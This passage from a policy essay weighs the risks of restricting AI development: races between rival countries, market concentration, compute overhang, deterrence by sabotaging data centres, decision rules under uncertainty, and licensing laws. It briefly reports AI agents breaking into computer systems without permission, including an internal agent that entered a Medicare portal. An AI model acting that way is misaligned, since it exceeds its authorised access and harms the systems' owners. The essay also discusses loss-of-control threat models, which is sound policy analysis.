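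Carlsmith uses invented figures for two rival countries to show why a country may do better not to race if its rival also holds back, contrary to the usual conclusion that each should race whatever the others do. In the example, the chance of extinction is 50% if one country builds superintelligence first and 60% if its rival does. If neither rushes, the chance eventually falls to 10%, and the two countries share influence over the future.

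Suppose the first country values a future it leads at 100, a future its rival leads at *v*, and extinction at zero. It values a shared future at the midpoint, (100 + *v*) / 2. If the rival holds back, the first country can expect 0.5 × 100 = 50 from rushing and 0.9 × (100 + *v*) / 2 from holding back. Holding back is better whenever *v* is above about 11, so the first country should rush only if it thinks a future led by its rival would be less than about a ninth as good as one it led itself.

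But if the rival is already rushing, holding back gives the first country only 0.4 × *v*, so it does better to rush and try to win. Each country's best choice is to copy the other. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all cooperate. A government that announces that its rivals are bound to cheat makes them more likely to cheat.

This reply fails for a government that doesn't believe in the danger or considers foreign domination worse than death, because it will rush whatever the others do. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and fear that similar reasoning could lead officials to accept a double-digit chance of losing control of AI. The argument from ceded advantage is therefore strong against a restriction that binds only the most careful country, but much weaker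 against one that rivals also obey and can check.

### Fewer suppliers

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* that nonproliferation, meaning any policy that limits how many actors can obtain powerful AI, makes society more fragile. Licences and bans on open-weight models leave fewer companies in the market. If hospitals, banks and power companies all use the same model, a criminal who finds one flaw can attack them all. Computer worms similarly spread quickly in the 2000s because so many machines ran Microsoft Windows. Narayanan and Kapoor add that only researchers at the few remaining companies would have the access needed for safety research. A society that relied on keeping the technology scarce would also be badly prepared if somebody leaked a model.

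Suppose ten companies each supply a tenth of the market, and each company's model has an independent 5% chance of a disastrous flaw in a given year. On average, 5% of customers suffer a failure each year. If the market is concentrated in one company with the same 5% risk, the average stays the same, but the chance that every customer suffers a failure at once rises from practically zero to 5%.

Now suppose the flaw is a loss of control, and a single escaped system could cause a worldwide catastrophe. If each company has a 5% chance of causing one each year, ten companies together have a chance of about 40%. Having ten companies instead of one therefore leaves society much less safe from an uncontrollable AI, even though it makes society much safer from a shared software flaw.

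Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that promoting competition and releasing models openly might make a superintelligence harder to control. They still recommend these policies, cautiously and with readiness to change course, because they think a superintelligence of that kind is unlikely. Someone who thinks it fairly likely could fully agree with them about monoculture and still want fewer developers.

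A supporter of restrictions can also reply that training the most advanced models is so expensive that only a few companies do it anyway. A safety rule that all of them can meet need not reduce their number. The argument about concentration is stronger against a ban on open-weight models, which gives customers fewer alternatives to those companies, and strongest against a single government project, which would leave only one developer.

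### What happens when a restriction ends?

A restriction may also make later progress more sudden. If developers stop training larger models but factories keep making chips, unused computing power builds up, and developers can use it all at once when the restriction ends. AI researchers call this an overhang. Carlsmith mentions the concern that such sudden progress could harm a society that had not had time to adapt.

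If the computing power used for developers' largest training run normally quadruples each year, the first new run after a two-year pause could use 16 times as much as the last one before it. Without the pause, researchers could have tested a model of intermediate size, and hospitals and banks would have had time to deal with its weaknesses.

Yet in this example the larger model arrives at the same time as it would have without a pause, because two years of normal growth would also have multiplied the computing power by 16. Because of the overhang, the pause eliminates the intermediate model without delaying the larger one. Researchers do gain two years to work on safety with existing models. Whether that outweighs the loss of the intermediate model depends on how much they can learn without it. Companies that could not train new models might also buy fewer chips, although they would still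 need chips to run the old ones.

A government can avoid much of the overhang by also limiting the supply of chips or by raising the permitted size of training runs in steps. Carlsmith prefers restraint at each new level of capability to a single pause followed by a renewed race. The risk of an overhang is therefore mainly an objection to badly designed pauses. It also has less evidence behind it than the other dangers considered here, because no government has ever paused AI development and then let it resume.

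### Sabotage and strikes on data centres

A restriction that countries do not accept voluntarily has to be enforced by threats, and threats can lead to war. Hendrycks and colleagues think states will make such threats even without a treaty. A country that races to build a superintelligence could lose control of it, or keep control and use it to dominate its rivals. Both outcomes endanger the rivals, so they have a reason to stop the project.

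Hendrycks and colleagues call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state would start by spying on a rival's AI projects. It might then secretly corrupt training data or make chips fail, as the Stuxnet computer worm secretly damaged Iran's nuclear programme. If that failed, it could launch an open cyberattack on a data centre's cooling or power supply, then bomb the data centre, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues expect that knowing rivals could do this would discourage any state from racing. They consider voluntary pauses unrealistic because armies want the capabilities that would trigger a pause, and because nobody can yet verify that the others have stopped.

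To keep the standoff stable, they want states to say in advance how they would respond to a dangerous project, and to get better at cyber sabotage so that they do not need missiles. They also want data centres built far from cities, and inspections that distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary services. AI systems might one day carry out these inspections, because they could report whether a project obeyed the rules without revealing its secrets.

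Carlsmith thinks this arrangement looks "dangerously unstable", partly because it would collapse if a country learned to defend its data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that burying a data centre would take three to five times as long as building a normal one, and that rivals could sabotage it during construction. That may be true of defences against bombs, but defences against hackers could improve quickly with better AI.

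In their proposal, Hendrycks and colleagues want each side to understand the other's attacks, so that nobody overreacts. But they also see an advantage in sabotage being hard to detect, since training runs often fail on their own. A country whose training run failed by accident might therefore blame a rival and retaliate for an attack that never happened. Nuclear deterrence has less of this problem because a nuclear explosion would not be mistaken for a software fault.

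The risk of war counts against a restriction only to the extent that the restriction raises it. Suppose there is a 10% chance that states enforcing a pause would have to bomb a data centre, and a 5% chance that the bombing would start a nuclear war. Enforcing the pause would then carry a 0.5% chance of nuclear war. But if rivals in an unrestricted race had a 20% chance of bombing each other's data centres, with the same chance of escalation, the risk without a pause would be 1%, and the pause would halve it. Supporters of an international agreement can fairly argue that inspections would make attacks less likely, but this argument works only if the major powers join. A coalition that tried to impose a pause on an unwilling nuclear-armed country would probably increase the risk of war.

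### Safeguards and their weaknesses

People who worry about these dangers have suggested ways to reduce them. Carlsmith mentions divided oversight, transparency requirements and sunset clauses, which end a power on a fixed date unless legislators renew it. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer several regulators to one. Cremer and Kemp want assemblies of ordinary citizens to examine drastic proposals and a wider group to approve them.

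| Safeguard | Danger it addresses | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Sunset clauses | Emergency powers that become permanent | Legislators may renew them without much thought, and developers can store up chips for the end date |
| Several independent overseers | Control by one official, agency or country | They may disagree, or act too slowly in an emergency |
| Published standards, reasons and records of surveillance | Abuse of power against a company or critic | Some of the information may help rivals or criminals |
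| Obligations that bind rivals equally, with inspections | Advantage ceded to less careful states | A country may hide a project or leave the agreement |
| Rules that several suppliers can meet | A single point of failure | More developers means more chances to lose control |
| Limits that rise in steps | A sudden jump when the restriction ends | Somebody must decide when each step is safe |
| Agreed responses to violations, and data centres far from cities | War over enforcement | If an attack would kill fewer people, leaders may be readier to order one |

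A safeguard against one risk can worsen another. A sunset clause protects people from permanent emergency rule, but its fixed end date makes an overhang worse. A government could address this by requiring a fresh vote on the enforcement powers while letting the technical limits rise gradually. Transparency exposes abuse, but disclosing technical methods may also help a rival catch up. A government could address this by publishing how officials used their powers while keeping the companies' methods secret.

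Safeguards also depend on people being willing to use them. Congress gave many of the Patriot Act's surveillance powers an expiry date at the end of 2005, then made most of them permanent in 2006. Cremer and Kemp trust democratic decisions to rule out the worst measures, noting that democracies prevent famines and are less likely to fight wars. But an elected legislature passed the Patriot Act when many voters were frightened. Democratic oversight probably works better if citizens debate the limits of emergency powers before an emergency.

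### Do both sides face the same standard of proof?

Nobody can calculate the probability that chip controls would lead to a permanent dictatorship, and critics of AI restrictions often make the same complaint about the probability of extinction. No such dictatorship has ever existed, and no trusted model predicts one. thedavidsj warns against drastic measures based on overconfident predictions of doom, but also thinks the risks from such measures are probably much greater than the risks they would prevent, without giving an estimate of either. This may be right, but it is a judgement about a speculative risk, like the prediction that AI will kill everyone.

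Researchers have documented AI agents that broke into computer systems without permission, and historians have documented governments that abused emergency powers. Neither body of evidence shows that the process would continue to a worldwide, irreversible catastrophe. Both extrapolations should therefore face the same standard of evidence. It is inconsistent to dismiss only the AI scenario as science fiction, or to accept a vivid story about an escaped AI while demanding statistics about tyranny.

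Governments have misused power for thousands of years, while AI agents have existed for only a few. The long record of abuse makes it very likely that some officials would misuse strong controls over AI. It is much weaker evidence that the misuse would be permanent, because most dictatorships have eventually fallen. The fear of a permanent dictatorship rests largely on the idea that AI would let a ruler watch everyone and do without human soldiers, which would require extremely powerful AI. People who doubt that AI will ever be capable enough to escape human control therefore have less reason to fear that it could make a dictator impossible to remove.

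If there is a presumption of liberty, serious doubt about whether a restriction helps or harms counts against it, even when both sides are held to the same standard. But neither a critic of a restriction nor a supporter can make their case just by describing a terrible outcome. To raise serious doubt, the critic has to explain how this particular rule would lead to that outcome. This is fairly easy for a world authority that controls every advanced chip, but hard for a rule that companies must report serious accidents.

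Unrestricted development may also put enormous power in the hands of one company or state. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that a country that won the race could use AI surveillance to support "an unshakable totalitarian regime". If the chance of a permanent AI dictatorship is 3% without a pause and 4% with one, the pause adds only one percentage point. If the pause also gave countries time to agree on checks and balances, the chance might fall to 2%, and preventing dictatorship would become a reason to pause. Carlsmith thinks some kinds of restraint could raise or lower this risk. He is most worried about plans in which one country or coalition uses AI-powered military dominance to impose restraint on everyone else, even if that coalition is democratic.

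## Which decision rules work when the probabilities cannot be trusted?

Suppose a government has to decide whether to ban a technology that might wipe out humanity. The ban would stop the technology, but the agency enforcing it would need so much power that it might impose a permanent dictatorship. Experts disagree about the probability of each catastrophe, and nobody has a trusted way to calculate either one. The government can't avoid both risks by doing nothing, because that would allow the technology.

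Philosophers, economists and lawyers have proposed several rules for such choices. Assigning rough values to the outcomes makes the rules easier to compare. Here, today's world counts as 0, safe use of the technology as 10, extinction as −100 and the dictatorship as −60. These numbers are invented. The table leaves out the possibility that both dangers are real.

| | Neither danger is real | The technology is dangerous | The ban is dangerous |
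|---|---|---|---|
| Allow the technology | 10 | −100 | 10 |
| Ban it | 0 | 0 | −60 |

### Expected value

The usual method is to multiply the value of each outcome by its probability, add up the results for each option and choose the option with the highest total. According to Legal Planet's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and Deep Uncertainty* (2022), cost-benefit analysis has been central to American rule-making since 1981, but it works only when officials can estimate probabilities with reasonable confidence. Decision theorists have not agreed on what to do about catastrophes when officials can't make those estimates.

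As before, let *h* be the probability that the technology causes a catastrophe and *c* the probability that the ban does. Allowing the technology is worth 10 − 110*h*, and banning it is worth −60*c*. The ban is therefore better when *h* exceeds about 9% plus just over half of *c*.

For AI, the estimates of *h* fall on both sides of that line. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reports that the middle 90% of answers from 1,321 AI researchers ranged from 0% to 70%. Kauk also put the question to 241 language models, whose answers varied much less and had a median of 10%. This agreement is weak evidence, because the models' answers probably reflect what people have written. 18% of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters.

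A range of probabilities is sometimes enough to make a decision. In *‘We simply do not know’*, the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who once ran the White House office that reviews regulations, gives the example of a rule that costs $100 million and has benefits of between $150 million and $5 billion. He argues that regulators should adopt it even if they have no idea where in that range the benefits fall. In the invented case, a government that knew only that *h* was below 9% should allow the technology. If it knew that *h* was above 15% and *c* below 10%, it should impose the ban. A range from 0% to 70% would be too wide to decide between the two.

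Treating every possibility as equally likely, a method that Sunstein calls essentially arbitrary, does not help either. If each column of the table has a one in three chance, allowing the technology scores about −27 and banning it −20, so the ban scores higher. But someone could split the first column into ten harmless futures, making 12 possibilities. Allowing the technology would then score higher, at about 1 against −5 for the ban, although the dangers have not changed.

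### Is a 5% risk a Pascal's wager?

A more basic objection to expected value is that a large enough loss can outweigh everything else. Suppose extinction counts as −100 billion rather than −100, because of all the people who would never be born. If the ban is safe, expected value then justifies it whenever *h* is above one in ten billion. This is why Narayanan and Kapoor compare such reasoning to Pascal's wager.

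It gives no usable answer in the two-sided case. A permanent dictatorship would also ruin the lives of everyone born later, so an opponent of the ban can assign it a value of −100 billion too. The decision then depends on which of two minuscule probabilities is larger, and nobody can tell. *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* makes a similar point about one-in-a-sextillion chances. Someone who takes such chances seriously must also consider that the main effect of their life might be to delay a stranger on the way home and so change which child the stranger conceives.

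A chance of several percent is too large to count as Pascalian. *Most small probabilities aren't Pascalian* points out that people routinely insure against one-in-a-million risks or try to prevent them. Even the 0.38% chance of extinction that the median superforecaster gave in 2022 is 3,800 times as high. Estimates are higher for smaller disasters, such as a million deaths or a loss of $100 billion. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) counted harms of that size as catastrophic and asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk. For 18 of them, the experts gave at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm within five years.

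In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor warn that even a 1% risk to billions of lives would imply drastic measures, such as stopping AI development. But if a 1% estimate is poorly supported, the problem is weak evidence, not a Pascal's wager. The low probability would not be a reason to ignore the risk if the estimate turned out to be sound.

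A high risk does not fully answer the objection, however, because what matters is the chance that an action makes a difference. In *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high*, Thornley (2026) imagines that God will toss a coin at the end of time to decide whether everyone goes to heaven or hell. A stranger in an alley offers to fix the toss in exchange for your wallet. The chance of hell is 50%, but that is no reason to pay, because the stranger almost certainly can't affect the coin.

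A restriction's chance of preventing the catastrophe is *p* × *r*, the reduction in risk. Thornley was writing about individuals who wonder whether to work on AI safety. One reader replied that people usually raise the question about whole societies, which have far more influence over AI than any individual. The reply is convincing for a government that can regulate the leading companies, but less so for a small country with no AI industry. If that country's law removed a ten-thousandth of a 5% risk, the law would have a one in 200,000 chance of preventing the catastrophe. That is still above one in a million, but the law's chance of causing harm could easily be larger.

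### Weak and strong precaution

The precautionary principle was meant for cases in which officials cannot wait for proof. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* gives the two best-known versions. Under the Rio Declaration of 1992, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. The Wingspread statement, which about 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists drew up in 1998, calls for precautions even if science has not fully established cause and effect, and puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity.

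The Rio Declaration contains a weak version of the precautionary principle, which few people would dispute. It stops the government from using uncertainty as an excuse for inaction, but does not determine whether the government should impose the ban. Druzin and colleagues derive a legal duty to regulate AI from similar wording and from the human right to life. People who might die because of a restriction have that right too, so the duty does not determine which restriction to choose.

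Wingspread is a strong version of the precautionary principle, which Sunstein argues in *Precautions & nature* is incoherent in its strongest forms. In the invented case, the technology and the ban both threaten serious harm, so the principle forbids both allowing the technology and banning it. Putting the burden of proof on proponents does not help, because the ban also has proponents, and they can't prove that it is safe. Genetically modified food is a real example. Some people feared it would damage the environment, but strict rules against it could have deprived very poor people of cheap nutrition.

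People can miss the contradiction if they consider only one danger at a time, an approach the philosopher Per Sandin has defended. He argues that when a surgeon prescribes antibiotics before an operation, the prescription is a precaution against infection, and the possibility of breeding resistant bacteria belongs to another context. Daniel Steel replies in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* that there is no good reason to leave a plausible and serious harm out of the decision. Steel seems right, especially when a state would cause the harm itself.

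A more precise rule is to choose the option with the lowest chance of catastrophe, and to treat options with the same chance as equally acceptable. The government would then impose the ban if *h* is greater than *c*. But suppose two policies each carry a 1% chance of extinction, and one will probably cure cancer while the other probably won't. The rule treats them as equally acceptable, although the first is obviously better. *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* (Stewart 2025) proves that a rule of this kind conflicts with the idea that a bad outcome should be as unlikely as possible, other things being equal, even if some probabilities and values cannot be compared. If the rule used benefits only to break ties, a trivial difference in the chance of catastrophe would outweigh any benefit.

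### Choosing the least bad worst case

Maximin means choosing the option whose worst outcome is the least bad, without using probabilities. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner illustrates it with two gambles. In the first, you either receive $100 or get shot. In the second, you either receive $50 or get a slap on the wrist. If you know nothing about the odds, you should probably take the second, because a slap on the wrist is much better than being shot. If you knew that the chance of being shot was one in ten million, you might well choose the first.

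Maximin compares options by their worst outcomes, however likely those are. In the invented case it favours the ban, because the ban's worst outcome is −60 and the alternative's is −100. If a permanent dictatorship would be worse than extinction, as some people may think, maximin favours the alternative.

A related rule, minimax regret, defines an option's regret in each column as how much better the government could have done, and picks the option whose largest regret is smallest. If the technology is dangerous, a government that allowed it could have done 100 points better. If the ban is dangerous, a government that imposed it could have done 70 points better, because it has the dictatorship and has lost the technology's benefits. The rule therefore favours the ban, as maximin does. If the dictatorship counts as −95, however, the ban's maximum regret rises to 105, so minimax regret favours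 allowing the technology, while maximin still favours the ban. Supporters of minimax regret like the weight it gives to forgone benefits. Hansson prefers maximin because he thinks precaution means avoiding the worst outcome.

Gardiner does not recommend maximin for every decision. Drawing on Rawls, he limits it to cases that meet four conditions:

1. Nobody has reliable probabilities for the outcomes.
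2. The people deciding care little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
3. The options that maximin rejects have unacceptable outcomes.
4. The threats are realistic.

Hopster reports that scholars of precaution all seem to accept something like the fourth condition, which rules out the case of the stranger in the alley.

The invented case meets the first condition, and both threats may be realistic. Allowing the technology could lead to extinction, which is unacceptable. But the ban's worst case is a permanent dictatorship, so it does not guarantee an acceptable minimum either. The second condition also fails for anyone who cares about the benefits, such as a patient waiting for a cure. So Gardiner's rule does not apply, and the government has to decide another way.

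Steel thinks this is a general weakness. Gardiner's conditions describe easy cases, where maximin and its rivals usually agree, and give little guidance about which rule to follow when a precaution is expensive or dangerous. Gardiner believed that climate change and genetically modified crops met his conditions. Sunstein remarks that the crops example now looks badly dated, which suggests that people can be too quick to decide that a technology's benefits hardly matter.

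### Sunstein's anti-catastrophe principle

Sunstein (2005) also proposes replacing the precautionary principle with a narrow "Anti-Catastrophe Principle" in *Reconstructing the Precautionary Principle*, a chapter of *Laws of Fear*. He argues that when people cannot assign probabilities to catastrophic risks they face, it makes sense to identify the worst outcomes and eliminate the worst of these. For other risks, he wants officials to pay close attention to costs and benefits.

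The example of arsenic in drinking water shows why he keeps the principle narrow. The Cato Institute's *Paralyzing Principle* (2002) reports that a stricter American limit would cost over $200 million a year. It might save as few as six lives a year, or more than 100 under the worst-case estimate of arsenic's harm, which works out to between $2 million and $33 million per life. Officials could reasonably disagree about such a rule, but they can compare these figures without asking which outcome would be catastrophic.

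In *‘We simply do not know’*, Sunstein answers several objections to using maximin even for catastrophes. Some economists deny that probabilities are ever truly unknown, because people's choices reveal what odds they assign. Sunstein replies that his two Labradors also make choices about cars and strangers, and nobody would infer that the dogs know the real odds. He gives more weight to the objection that such uncertainty is rare, since officials can often give a range of probabilities.

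He also accepts that maximin can be foolish. Suppose a technology might bring $2 billion a year in net benefits or, at worst, lose $10 million. Following maximin would mean banning it to avoid a fairly small loss. He therefore asks how far apart the options' worst cases are and how much people would give up by following maximin. Officials may be able to answer both questions roughly even when they know nothing about the odds.

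On the invented scale, extinction is 40 points worse than dictatorship, but the ban risks a loss of 60. Whether that makes extinction "much worse" is a matter of judgement that the principle doesn't settle. The principle more clearly supports a milder restriction, such as a safety inspection whose worst case is −2, if it would really prevent the catastrophe, because people would give up very little.

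Sunstein ends by saying "well, so be it" to the possibility that we will take too many precautions. That attitude is reasonable for flood defences, but it is harder to accept when a precaution means punishing people who may have done nothing dangerous, or when the precaution might itself be catastrophic.

### Steel's consistency and efficiency

Steel tries to keep a precautionary principle that can recommend action without contradicting itself. He thinks each version of the principle needs three parts: how bad the possible harm must be, how strong the evidence for it must be, and what people should do about it. He also requires the precaution to be proportionate, which means it must be consistent and efficient. A precaution is consistent if the version of the principle used to justify it does not also count against it. Efficiency requires people to prefer the least burdensome of the consistent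 precautions.

One version of the precautionary principle might be to ban any activity if scientists can describe a plausible way for it to cause a catastrophe. This rule supports banning the technology, but it also supports forbidding the ban, assuming that the ban's route to dictatorship is equally plausible. This version therefore fails the consistency demand and can't justify the ban. Steel's example is the American invasion of Iraq in 2003. If no version could consistently recommend a preemptive war there, the precautionary principle could not justify one. Proposals to bomb rogue data centres face the same difficulty.

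The government can respond by raising the standard of evidence until only one of the dangers meets it, or by choosing a weaker precaution. Steel points out that a fixed threshold of evidence does not by itself remove the contradiction, because both dangers may meet it. But it does make the argument depend on evidence about particular mechanisms, which is also needed to meet the clarity requirement. A weaker precaution, such as testing the technology before release, may have no plausible route to catastrophe, which would make it easy to justify.

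Efficiency makes sense only for comparing measures that reduce the risk by about the same amount. Otherwise, the government could choose the cheapest consistent precaution, which might be publishing a leaflet. Efficiency therefore cannot show that testing is an adequate substitute for a ban.

The other weak point is the word "catastrophe". A review of Steel's *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* discusses his climate policy example. Steel counts severe harm to many millions of people as catastrophic, but not the estimated cost of an effective carbon tax, 1% to 3.5% of world output by 2050. The reviewer asks how to compare a health catastrophe with an economic one, and finds no general answer in the book. Two people could accept the same version of the principle and reach opposite conclusions about AI if only one of them regards ten years of intrusive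 surveillance as a catastrophe.

### What does Tokson's use of maximin imply for AI?

Tokson considers AI a prime example of a technology to which maximin should apply. In his view, regulation is justified if it reduces a meaningful catastrophic risk. A California bill would have imposed basic safety requirements on AI developers. Tokson described it as a small step in the right direction two weeks before the governor vetoed it.

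Maximin does not support that bill. Basic safety requirements might make extinction less likely, but they would not make it impossible, so the worst case would be extinction with or without them. Under strict maximin, even a law that halved the risk would be no better than no law. It might be slightly worse, because companies would have paid to comply before the catastrophe.

Maximin judges each policy by its worst possible outcome, and only a restriction that rules out extinction improves that outcome. The rule therefore pushes a government away from modest safety laws and towards a complete, worldwide ban. Such a ban is also the kind of restriction most likely to have a terrible worst case, such as a war over enforcement. If the ban might also fail to prevent extinction, its worst case could be a dictatorship followed by extinction. That is worse than extinction alone, so maximin would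 favour allowing the technology.

Dictatorship is a danger with or without restrictions on AI. In a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert gave a roughly 25% chance that, if AI progress is rapid, two of the eight democracies among today's ten largest economies will have become authoritarian by 2040. Authoritarian rule in two countries is much less serious than a permanent world dictatorship, but a list of worst cases would have to include dictatorship both for restricting AI and for not restricting it.

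Tokson's conclusion is easier to defend than the maximin rule he uses to reach it. His references to a "nontrivial" risk and a reduction in it are rough claims about probability, which maximin ignores. His case for basic safety requirements works better as an expected-value argument with wide ranges for the estimates. The requirements might remove a useful share of a serious risk, and their own worst case is probably mild.

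### Keeping options open

The rules so far treat the decision as final. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed why this can be a mistake, using the choice of whether to develop a natural area that nobody could later restore. If people expect to learn more about what the area is worth, preserving it for now has an additional value, because they can still develop it next year but can't undo development. This value, now often called option value, exists even if people aren't unusually cautious. Claude Henry published a similar result the same year.

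Suppose the government can also pause the technology for two years, which lowers its benefits from 10 to 9. Research during the pause will show whether the technology is dangerous, and the government will then either lift the pause or make it permanent. If the pause itself is safe, it is better than an immediate permanent ban at any value of *h* below 100%, because the government can still impose the ban later. It is also better than allowing the technology whenever *h* is above about 1%.

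This is a big improvement on the choice between allowing and banning, which depended on whether *h* was above 9%. Someone who puts the risk at 2% and someone who puts it at 60% could both support the pause without having to agree on a probability that neither can calculate.

The result depends on how likely research is to reveal a real danger. If the chance is one in five, the pause is better than allowing the technology only when *h* is above about 5%. If research would reveal nothing, the pause loses a point for no benefit. The same argument could also be used to extend the pause repeatedly, since two more years might always teach researchers something more. A pause therefore needs an exit condition, or option value could become an excuse for never deciding.

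Opponents of restrictions can use the same reasoning to argue that governments should wait for better evidence, because they can always regulate later. Sunstein quotes American guidance that told officials to consider deferring a decision when they lacked data, though it warned that delay has costs too. Waiting keeps options open if a mistake would be reversible. A company can withdraw a model that runs only on its own servers, so a government may be able to let people use it and watch what happens. That approach would not work for open-weight models or for risks of extinction.

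Option value also counts against restrictions that are hard to undo. Suppose *h* is 5%, and the two-year pause might become permanent even if research shows the technology to be safe. If a permanent pause would only lose the benefits, the pause is better than allowing the technology as long as the chance of its becoming permanent is below about 47%. If a permanent pause would mean the dictatorship, that chance must be below about 6%. A national limit on training runs keeps options open if it has a sunset clause. A world authority with its own police and control over every advanced chip might be hard to undo, even if its founders called it temporary.

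Few restrictions are completely irreversible. The reviewer of Steel's book notes that Steel uses "irreversible" for damage that takes a long time to repair, and asks how long is too long. A control system that would take 30 years to dismantle is less permanent than extinction, but it would last for much of the life most adults have left. We should therefore compare mistakes by both how long they would last and how bad they would be in the meantime.

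Option value still requires rough probabilities, but they can be less accurate than those that expected value requires in a choice between allowing and banning. The verdicts below use the invented values, and only the last row includes the pause as an option.

| Rule | What the government needs to know | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | The probability and value of each outcome, or narrow enough ranges | Ban if *h* is above about 9% plus just over half of *c* |
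| Weak precautionary principle | That the threat is serious | None: uncertainty does not rule out a ban |
| Strong precautionary principle | That an activity threatens serious harm | Forbids both allowing and banning |
| Lowest chance of catastrophe | Which catastrophe is more likely | Ban if *h* is greater than *c* |
| Maximin | Which worst case is worse | Ban, unless dictatorship is worse than extinction or the ban might fail |
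| Minimax regret | The value of each outcome | Ban, unless dictatorship counts as worse than −90 |
| Gardiner's conditions | Whether the guaranteed minimum is acceptable and the lost gains matter little | None: the ban guarantees no acceptable minimum |
| Sunstein's anti-catastrophe principle | Roughly how far apart the worst cases are, and what the precaution gives up | Unclear for the ban, favourable to an effective restriction with a mild worst case |
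| Steel's consistency and efficiency | How good the evidence is for each danger | Rejects the ban if both dangers meet the same standard of evidence |
| Option value | What research may reveal, and which mistakes people can undo | Pause if *h* is above about 1%, research will reveal the danger and the government can lift the pause |

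## Does licensing AI developers pass the test?

Sunstein and Steel both offer reasons to prefer a milder precaution, such as a safety inspection, when a full ban might itself be catastrophic. Licensing requires a developer to pass an inspection before going ahead. How much this lowers the risk depends on how good the inspection is, and nobody has a settled way to inspect an AI system for the worst outcomes.

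### How a licence would work

In the basic arrangement Carlsmith describes, AI companies keep competing and keep their methods secret from one another. But before a company takes its next potentially dangerous step, it files a safety case with a government body that takes no part in the AI race. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A company might argue that its AI model cannot do great harm, or that it could but safeguards will prevent it. Officials check the argument and approve or refuse the step.

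A licensing law first has to define who must apply, whether by computing power, revenue or what a model can do. A bill from Senator Mark Warner uses capability. It defines a frontier model as one that performs well at tasks that seriously endanger national security, the economy or public health, or that somebody could modify to do so (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026). This definition tracks the danger better than computing power does, but developers may not know whether a model qualifies until they have built it.

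The law must also specify whether companies need permission to train a model, use it internally, or release it. Release is the easiest step to police, but a release licence would not have covered the OpenAI agent that broke into Australia's Medicare portal, because that agent was internal. In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, Lorica (2026) thinks requiring companies to evaluate internal models before using them to develop successors is more practical, at least in principle. Lorica, who is cautious about new regulation, still asks who would set the criteria and who would decide that a model was safe enough. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups told Senate leaders in September that the government must set binding standards and require independent audits.

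A company that is refused a license could fix the problem and reapply, or appeal to a court. If officials refuse only the release, the finished model stays on the company's servers, where employees may use it and spies may steal it. Refusing the training run avoids this, but officials then have to judge a system before it is built.

### Aircraft, medicines and reactors

The US Federal Aviation Administration approves a new aircraft design after the manufacturer shows, through analysis and test flights, that it meets published standards. A drug company needs permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to begin human trials, and again to sell a new drug. Before approving a reactor, nuclear regulators examine its design and how it would cope with specified accidents.

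Aircraft, drug and nuclear regulators have knowledge that an AI regulator would lack. Aircraft inspectors have a century of crash reports, and drug reviewers can compare patients who took a drug with patients who did not. Nuclear power is the closest comparison to AI, because regulators licensed the first commercial reactors with almost no record of accidents. They required backup cooling and strong containment buildings. Engineers later estimated the chance of a meltdown from the failure rates of pumps and valves, but nobody has comparable failure rates for the parts of a neural network.

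Prior approval can fail even when the standards are good. The US aviation regulator let Boeing's own employees do much of the checking on the 737 MAX, and two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. Regulators delegate such work partly because the manufacturer's engineers know the aircraft best. An AI regulator would have the same problem, and probably a worse one, because so many of the experts work for the companies it would license.

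### What existing laws require

None of the four best-known Western laws on frontier AI requires official approval before a company releases a general-purpose model.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is mainly a disclosure law. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar but allows only 72 hours for incident reports. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must comply, and the state has opened registration for them. Registering is much less demanding than getting a licence, because it does not depend on whether a model is safe.

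ML Strategies describes Illinois's SB 315 as the first state law to require annual independent audits of frontier AI. The audits begin in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An annual audit cannot serve as approval for each model when a company releases several a year.

The EU AI Act (2024) goes further. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if a company trains it with more than 10²⁵ operations. The company must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The Commission can later require the company to restrict or withdraw the model. The Act requires an independent body to check some products before sale, such as certain medical devices that use AI, but this requirement does not cover frontier models as such.

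### Federal proposals in 2026

The bill closest to full licensing comes from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. A summary from Sanders' office, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, describes a permanent ban on superintelligence and a pause in advanced development until a new agency has rules and review processes. Advanced systems would then need federal approval before deployment, and violators could face up to 20 years in prison, according to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026).

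A draft Senate bill would let the government block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and let the company challenge the decision in federal court. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that negotiators disagreed about who should run the safety tests. The talks had stalled by 29 September, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

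Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would instead make developers join a government testing programme. Their bill, as posted on Congress.wiki, would forbid anyone to deploy an advanced system without complying, with fines of at least $1 million a day. Senator Marsha Blackburn's office has published a draft with the same condition. Warner's bill would require companies to give the National Security Agency a model's weights at least 21 days before release, according to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026*.

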